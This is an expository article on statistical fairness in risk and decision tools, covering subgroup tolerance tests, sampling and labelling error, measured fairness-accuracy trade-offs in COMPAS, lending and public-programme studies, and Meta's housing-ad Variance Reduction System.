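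Testing every possible group includes testing each person as a group of one. Stewart shows that a score is calibrated to within ε for all groupings only if it is within ε of the true outcome for every individual. With a tolerance of five points, everyone who reoffends would need a score of at least 0.95. For sufficiency, any tolerance below 100 points is as strict as a tolerance of zero, because the tool must still never give a reoffender and a non-reoffender the same score.

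Even a sensible list of groups quickly becomes long. Himmelreich and colleagues count three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, for 2,592 combinations. If 100,000 applicants were spread evenly over these combinations, each would have about 39 people, and a measured approval rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ±16 percentage points. Diana and colleagues prove a similar result for caps on the worst group's error. How well a cap met in the sample holds in the population depends largely on the size of the smallest group.

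### A tolerance that depends on group size

Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by weighting each gap by the group's share of the population. For every group G on their list, they require

share of G × |rate in G − overall rate| ≤ ε.

Without an adjustment like this, tiny groups would dominate the test. A group of one person has an approval rate of either 0% or 100%, so it will nearly always have one of the largest gaps. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* (2026) also uses a one-person group to argue for weights, in its case for software that sorts people into clusters.

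The trouble is what the weights allow. With ε set at one percentage point:

| Group's share of the population | Largest permitted difference from the overall rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% or less | No limit |

Himmelreich and colleagues object that the rule protects small groups least, many of which are the disadvantaged minorities that fairness criteria are supposed to protect. Using the weights also confuses tolerance with sampling error, which depends on how many people are in a group, not their share of the population. If a million people apply, a group with a 1% share has 10,000 members, and the lender can measure their approval rate to within about one point. The weighted rule would still let the lender refuse all of them.

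The weights can also discourage developers from collecting data. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of a minority. If the minority makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, or 0.7 points. If the developer collects more records and the minority's share rises to 20%, the weighted gap grows to 14 points, even though the model is no worse.

Himmelreich and colleagues would instead hold every group to the same standard and put the burden of proof on the developer. In their pessimistic test, a model that is right about a share m of a group with n members gets credit only for

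m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

A measured accuracy of 80% counts as about 73% for a group of 100 people and about 67% for a group of 25. This gives the developer a reason to collect more data on small groups, but a good model may fail the test for years because too few people from some group have applied.

Other methods get more out of small samples, but each has limits. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) improves the estimate for each group by using data from the others. It gave useful estimates of a COVID-19 model's errors for Black patients from data with only 11 false negatives in that group, but the intervals for American Indian and Alaska Native patients remained too wide. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) applies its constraint only to sets of subgroups that are large enough, which leaves some people outside it. An auditor could also merge small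 groups, but *Available Guardrails* (2026) warns that merging them for statistical reasons can combine categories that need to stay separate. For example, an audit that merges Black women and white women into "women" cannot find a gap between them.

### Errors that a larger sample doesn't fix

All these tests assume that the records show people's groups and outcomes correctly, and that future applicants will resemble past ones. If either assumption is false, more data will narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the error in it.

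Lenders often don't know applicants' race, so auditors guess it from names or addresses. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, they shrink the measured gap. Suppose the true approval rates are 50% for group A and 40% for group B, and a fifth of the people recorded in each group actually belong to the other. The recorded rates are then 48% and 42%, so a 10-point gap looks like 6. Mistakes that are related to the decisions can instead widen the measured gap. Suppose the true rates are the same, but the auditor infers race from neighbourhoods, and a fifth of group B lives in group A's neighbourhoods. These applicants are richer than the rest of group B, and 60% of them are approved, compared with 35% of the rest. If the two groups are equally large, the auditor records rates of about 52% and 35%, so the 10-point gap looks like 17.

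Errors in recorded outcomes distort any criterion that depends on Y. Studies of COMPAS, for example, count people as reoffenders only if the police arrest them again. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, and a tool labels 70% of the reoffenders in each group high risk. Among people who don't reoffend, it wrongly labels 38% in the first group and 30% in the second. The police catch 90% of reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second, and the records count everyone else as a non-reoffender. The measured false positive rate is then 40% in both groups, because the second group's recorded false positives include many more actual reoffenders. The measured rates therefore don't show the eight-point gap that harms the more heavily policed group.

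Populations also change. Suppose a lender approves 60% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones, regardless of group. If 80% of group A and 70% of group B are salaried, the approval rates are 54% and 51%, within a five-point tolerance. If a factory closes and group B's salaried share falls to 50%, its approval rate drops to 45% and the gap rises to nine points, though the lender has changed nothing. *Available Guardrails* warns that a certificate can still look valid after such a shift. According to *Conformal Policy Control*, researchers extended Seldonian algorithms in 2022 to cover changes in a population's make-up between training and use.

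A lender can instead keep testing. A yearly average would hardly register the factory closure at first, because eleven months with a three-point gap and one month with a nine-point gap average only 3.5 points. Monthly tests would respond faster, but with 400 applicants per group each month, the measured gap is uncertain by about ±7 points. Twelve tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would also raise at least one false alarm in up to 46% of years. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops tolerance tests that an auditor can use while evidence is still arriving.

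## Measured gains and costs of relaxing fairness constraints

A lender that fails its test has to narrow the gap, and will want to know how much it must give up. The earlier examples used invented lenders, but researchers have measured the loss on real records, mostly those of American defendants. Their estimates range from almost nothing to a 9% rise in violent crime, and much of the difference comes from what they counted.

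### Pretrial release

Baumann and Heitz compared their most accurate rule for detaining defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS records with one that equalises false positive rates. They split the records ten times, each time fitting the cut-offs on two-thirds and testing them on the rest. They measured success by accuracy, which gives equal weight to a needless detention and a missed reoffender.

| | One cut-off | Equal false positive rates |
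|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs (Black, white defendants) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.51, 0.44 |
| False positive rate, Black defendants | 35% | 30% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 21% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 66.8% | 66.2% |

Closing the 14-point gap in false positive rates led to only six more mistakes per 1,000 defendants. But of every 100 people in each group who would not have reoffended, the court would detain nine more white defendants and five fewer Black defendants. This isn't pure levelling down, since some Black defendants gain, but the gap closed mostly because more white defendants would be detained needlessly. Overall accuracy changes little because the lower cut-off for white defendants also leads the court to detain more people who would have reoffended.

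Baumann and Heitz also plotted rules that achieve partial parity. Zeng and colleagues proved that each further point of equality reduces accuracy by at least as much as the last, so halving the gap should lose at most half of the 0.6 points of accuracy. Stopping at a seven-point gap would therefore avoid between three and six of the mistakes per 1,000 defendants that full parity would add. That is a weak reason to leave Black defendants with a higher risk of needless detention. A better reason to stop early is to spare the white defendants whom full parity would detain, and a court that cares about them should count needless detentions directly.

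*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* gives more alarming figures from the same county, Broward County in Florida. It covers 3,377 defendants and counts only violent reoffending within two years. Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants. The rule that prevented the most violent crime detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%. Three fairness constraints had these estimated effects, averaged over 100 random splits of the data:

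| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

("Low risk" means that the court would release the person if it considered only safety.)

The 7% increase in violent crime and the 0.6-point loss of accuracy are closer than they look. A loss of accuracy that sounds trivial can mean a serious number of additional victims. Suppose a court detains 300 of 1,000 defendants and, under the safest rule, 100 of those released commit a violent crime. A 7% increase means releasing seven more people who commit one. If the court still detains 300, it must also detain seven more people who would not have. Those 14 additional mistakes lower accuracy by 1.4 points.

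Partial parity matters more in this respect. Halving the gap in false positive rates would avoid at least half of the extra violent crime, or about four of the seven cases in this example, but would leave a gap of nine percentage points. The paper also mentions ways to reduce the harm from equalizing the rates, such as supervising defendants outside jail or offering them social services. Treating the 7% as fixed assumes that a court can only detain people or release them without support.

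### Whether the cost is overstated

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that the drop in measured accuracy under fairness constraints isn't really a loss to society. Measured accuracy fell in their own tests, but they object that the records show only whom the police arrested, while a court wants to know who will commit a crime.

When police catch reoffenders from different groups at different rates, a fairness constraint can look harmful in the arrest records and still prevent crime. Suppose a court can detain one of two defendants. The Black defendant has a 40% chance of rearrest and the white defendant a 35% chance, so a court relying on the records would detain the Black defendant. If the police catch 80% of Black reoffenders but only 50% of white ones, the Black defendant's true chance of reoffending is 50% and the white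 defendant's is 70%. A constraint that led the court to detain the white defendant instead would lower its measured accuracy but prevent more crime.

How much this matters depends on how biased arrests are. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a meta-analysis in which police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones, and figures showing that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but about 12.5% of illegal drug users. Their evidence on violent offences, the only ones counted in the 7% and 9% estimates, is less direct and relies partly on comparing arrests with convictions.

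They accept that a constraint could overcorrect, but say it does not reduce safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests. To show that the bias is large, they estimate that COMPAS gives Black defendants risk scores 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people, and they cite another study that found an 11% racial gap in pretrial detention. But neither figure measures how much more readily the police arrest Black people for the same conduct. The variables they list for the COMPAS comparison include age, legal status and marital status but not prior arrests, so the "otherwise similar" people may have had different records.

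Their tests of fairer models have a separate problem. They used the grid search from the reductions approach to train models under statistical parity and equalized odds, then checked the predictions against later arrests for 1,244 people. Adding up their counts gives:

| Model | Labelled high risk | Wrongly labelled high risk | Reoffenders missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, first search | 300 | 90 | 231 | 74.2% |
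| Statistical parity | 23 | 3 | 421 | 65.9% |
| Most accurate, second search | 431 | 141 | 151 | 76.5% |
| Equalized odds | 219 | 39 | 261 | 75.9% |

(The article uses "positive" for high risk in one part and for low risk in another. This table assumes the second meaning, because under the first, Black defendants would have reoffended less often than others, contrary to the records.)

The parity model reached near-equality by labelling 98% of people low risk. Labelling everybody low risk would have been right 64.5% of the time, so the model had lost nearly all its value. Biased arrests may explain why some Black defendants' scores are too high, but they don't justify flagging almost no one. Separate cut-offs could probably have achieved parity with far fewer mistakes.

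The equalized odds model lost 0.6 points of accuracy, the same as in Baumann and Heitz's test, but it labelled half as many people high risk. It missed 110 more reoffenders (a 73% increase) and wrongly labelled 102 fewer people (a 72% fall), and these changes almost cancelled out in the accuracy figure. People worried about crime would judge the result differently from people worried about needless detention, but both changes come mainly from the model's greater leniency. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* kept the number of detainees fixed, which avoided confusing the effect of leniency with that of the fairness constraint.

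This model also only partly achieved equalized odds. Among people who did not reoffend, the gap in high-risk labels between Black defendants and others fell from 17 points to 5. Among people who did reoffend, it fell only from 26 points to 21.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right that nobody should read a loss of accuracy in predicting rearrests as a number of extra crimes, but they haven't shown that the true loss is zero. If a court knew how much arrest records exaggerated Black defendants' risk, it could correct the scores by that amount. The corrected scores might still leave a gap between groups, or reverse it, so parity is not necessarily the right correction.

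They also describe an earlier study by Leying Zou and Khern-am-nuai of American mortgage applications from 2019. A fairness constraint cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals of Black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals of other applicants rose by 6%. Accuracy fell by about three points. However, the model had learned to copy lenders' past decisions, so its errors were disagreements with those decisions, and most of the additional ones were approvals of people whom lenders had refused. The figures don't show how many of these people would have repaid, so they don't establish whether the constraint would cost a bank money.

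### Capping the worst group's rate

Diana and colleagues capped every group's false positive rate using 4,904 of the COMPAS records, with groups defined by race and by sex. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in the worst-off group. The overall error was 39% with a cap of 5%, and with a cap of zero, which a court can meet by releasing everybody, it was 44%.

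On the same records, another of their models kept every group's error at or below about 32.5%, so the lowest overall error can't have been much higher than that. Cutting the worst group's false positive rate from 37% to 5% therefore reduced accuracy by at least six points, or roughly 0.2 points for each point cut. Cutting the rate from 5% to zero reduced accuracy by a full point for each point cut. This is the clearest measured case for relaxing a constraint, but only because the strict version, which allows no false positives, is absurd. Even at 5%, the tool had lost more than half of its advantage over releasing everyone.

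Diana and colleagues also compared two models on overall error. The model that minimised the highest group error rate had rates between 29.5% and 32.5% across groups. The model trained to equalise error rates had rates of about 38% to 39%. Every group therefore had a higher error rate under the equalised model, including the group that had started with the highest.

Equality alone can't explain that result, because adding errors only in the groups with lower error rates would have equalized all groups at 32.5% without hurting the worst-off one. The further loss of about six points came from the training method and the kind of model it could produce. Both sets of results come from the training records, so error rates might be higher for new defendants.

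### Programmes with few places

The estimates are lowest where an organisation is choosing whom to help. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four such choices:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, had to decide which of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties to inspect first.
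- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- An imagined programme would help 1,000 teachers whose requests on the charity website DonorsChoose might go unfunded.

The study measured fairness by the true positive rate, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. It set a separate cut-off for each group to equalise this rate on past data, then applied the cut-offs to a later period. Before the adjustment, the gaps were large. In Kansas, the programme would have reached white people in need at a rate 40% to 100% higher than the rate for Black people in need. Afterwards, the rates were nearly equal. In all four settings, the share of places that went to people who needed them changed by less than one percentage point.

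A programme can close a large gap between groups with only a small loss in accuracy. Suppose it has 500 places, and 1,500 people in each of two groups need help. It reaches 150 of them in group A and 100 in group B, and the other 250 places go to people who don't need them. People in need are therefore 50% more likely to get help if they are in group A. The programme then moves 50 places from group A to group B. The people who lose a place each had a 52% chance of needing it, and those who gain one each have a 48% chance. The programme now reaches 26 fewer people in need in group A and 24 more in group B, which makes 124 in each. The total falls from 250 to 248, so the share of places that go to people in need falls by 0.4 percentage points, from 50% to 49.6%.

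Equality causes little loss here because the programme replaces some people with others whose need is almost the same, and because it reaches few people in either group. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that the loss would be larger if a programme had places for many more people, or if the model predicted need much better in one group than in the other. They found no sign of a larger loss when they varied the number of places in Kansas, but they didn't test a case where the model was much more accurate for one group.

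The statistical tests found no significant loss, but the limit of one point is more informative. One point amounts to five people in Kansas and 100 students in El Salvador, so whether a loss is negligible depends partly on the size of the programme.

The argument for a permitted gap is much weaker in cases like these. If Kansas accepted a minimum ratio of 0.8, Black people in need could be a fifth less likely to get help, and at most five of the 500 places would be better used. The county might still need to allow for chance when checking the results, because the results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied considerably between periods.

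Rodolfa and colleagues relied on separate cut-offs for each group, which could be illegal in some settings. An employer that can't legally use them may face a larger loss than these figures show.

### Whether there is a trade-off at all

In the draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) rejects the idea of a general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. He finds the idea in a Google white paper on regulating AI, in a 2023 funding call from the American military research agency DARPA, and in work on management, psychology and law.

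He argues that some fairness criteria already include accuracy. Equalized odds compares error rates, so he concludes that "fairness itself demands accuracy". This doesn't follow, because error rates can be both equal and high. For example, Diana and colleagues trained an equal-error model on the COMPAS records that was less accurate for every group than the alternative.

His argument about what models predict is stronger. An employer wants good workers, but its software may select people who resemble current staff. If the current staff are mostly men because of past bias, a fairness constraint could make the software worse at finding similar people but better at finding good workers. Whether it does depends on the case, as with arrests.

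Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite Emily Black and colleagues, who argue that many models usually predict an outcome equally well, and that some of them have smaller disparities. The search for less discriminatory alternatives is based on this argument.

If the population, the information and the target stay the same, adding a constraint can't improve the best possible rule, though it may leave it unchanged. But few organisations use the best possible rule, and many predict the wrong thing. Fixing those problems may improve both fairness and accuracy. Rodolfa and colleagues show that the remaining trade-off can be tiny, while the pretrial studies suggest that it can be substantial. A decision maker who rejects a fairness constraint because of the trade-off should therefore have to measure how large it is.

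### How far the COMPAS and Adult results carry over

The four COMPAS studies all draw on records that ProPublica collected in Broward County, with different exclusions, so their results are not independent. If the county's policing or the way ProPublica prepared the data distorted one result, it probably distorted the others too.

ProPublica made at least one mistake. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, it applied a two-year cut-off only to people who had not reoffended, which left too many reoffenders in the data. In the corrected sample they used, about 42% of Black defendants and 29% of everyone else had reoffended, compared with ProPublica's 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants.

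The records are also a poor guide to people whom judges kept in jail, because nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The predictions are weak too. A model that is right two-thirds of the time gives many people middling scores, so moving a cut-off changes decisions that were nearly no better than chance. This helps explain why Baumann and Heitz found such a small loss. A tool with sharper scores might lose more for each person whose decision changes, although it might also start with a smaller gap.

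The Adult data are even further from a real decision. No bank or employer has to guess which people in a census earned more than $50,000, so losing a point of accuracy costs no money and harms no one. Researchers can use such data to test which of two methods gets closer to the Pareto frontier, as Wilms and Heitz do with blind models and separate cut-offs, but not to measure what a lender would lose.

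Each further point of reduction in the disparity between groups brings a larger loss. This pattern follows from a theorem, so it carries over to other settings better than the size of the loss measured in one Florida county. The size depends on how many people score near the cut-off, how differently the groups' scores are spread, and how much is lost with each mistake. A bank with good scores can calculate all of this for its own applicants, so it has little reason to use the Florida estimate.

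### A tolerance in use: housing advertisements on Facebook

Meta, Facebook's owner, has run a system with a numerical tolerance. An advertiser chooses an eligible audience, and Meta's software selects who in that audience sees the advertisement. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated against users, and they settled within days. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly relate to protected characteristics.

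Meta also built the Variance Reduction System. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023) explains that the targets are based on the variance, which is the difference between the eligible audience and the people who actually see an advertisement, by sex and by estimated race or ethnicity. Guidehouse, the independent reviewer, calculates the variance using Earth Mover's Distance, which here is roughly the share of the audience that would have to change group for the two to match. If the eligible audience is 50% women and the actual audience is 42% women, the variance for sex is 8%.

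The agreement sets limits on the variance and on how many advertisements may exceed them. One report by Guidehouse gives these figures, where the required share is apparently the agreed minimum:

| | Variance | Required share of advertisements | Achieved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% or less | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| Sex | 5% or less | 73.4% | 86.7% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% or less | 74.0% | 80.1% |
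| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% or less | 52.6% | 57.6% |

Guidehouse later reported shares of 81.3% and 58.8% for race and ethnicity. Nearly one advertisement in five still had a variance above 10%.

This target permits both a gap and a share of exceptions, and both are generous to Meta. If 20% of an eligible audience is Black, an advertisement can stay within the 10% limit when only 10% of the people who see it are Black. The exceptions may have any variance. Because the target concerns only the make-up of the audience, Meta could meet it by showing an advertisement to more people in the neglected group or to fewer people in the other, and the second option would be levelling down.

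The reports check Meta's arithmetic more than they measure the system's effects. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse calculated them from data Meta supplied, and it created synthetic data for further checks because more detailed records were unavailable. It counted how often people saw advertisements, which doesn't show whether anyone found a home or what the change cost advertisers. So even this deployed system provides no estimate of what a stricter tolerance would have cost.

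Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend the system to job and credit advertisements. The Justice Department had secured court oversight and regular reviews only through June 27, 2026. The compliance reports can't show whether housing advertisements have stayed within the limits since then, and outsiders can't easily check, because Meta holds the data on both audiences.
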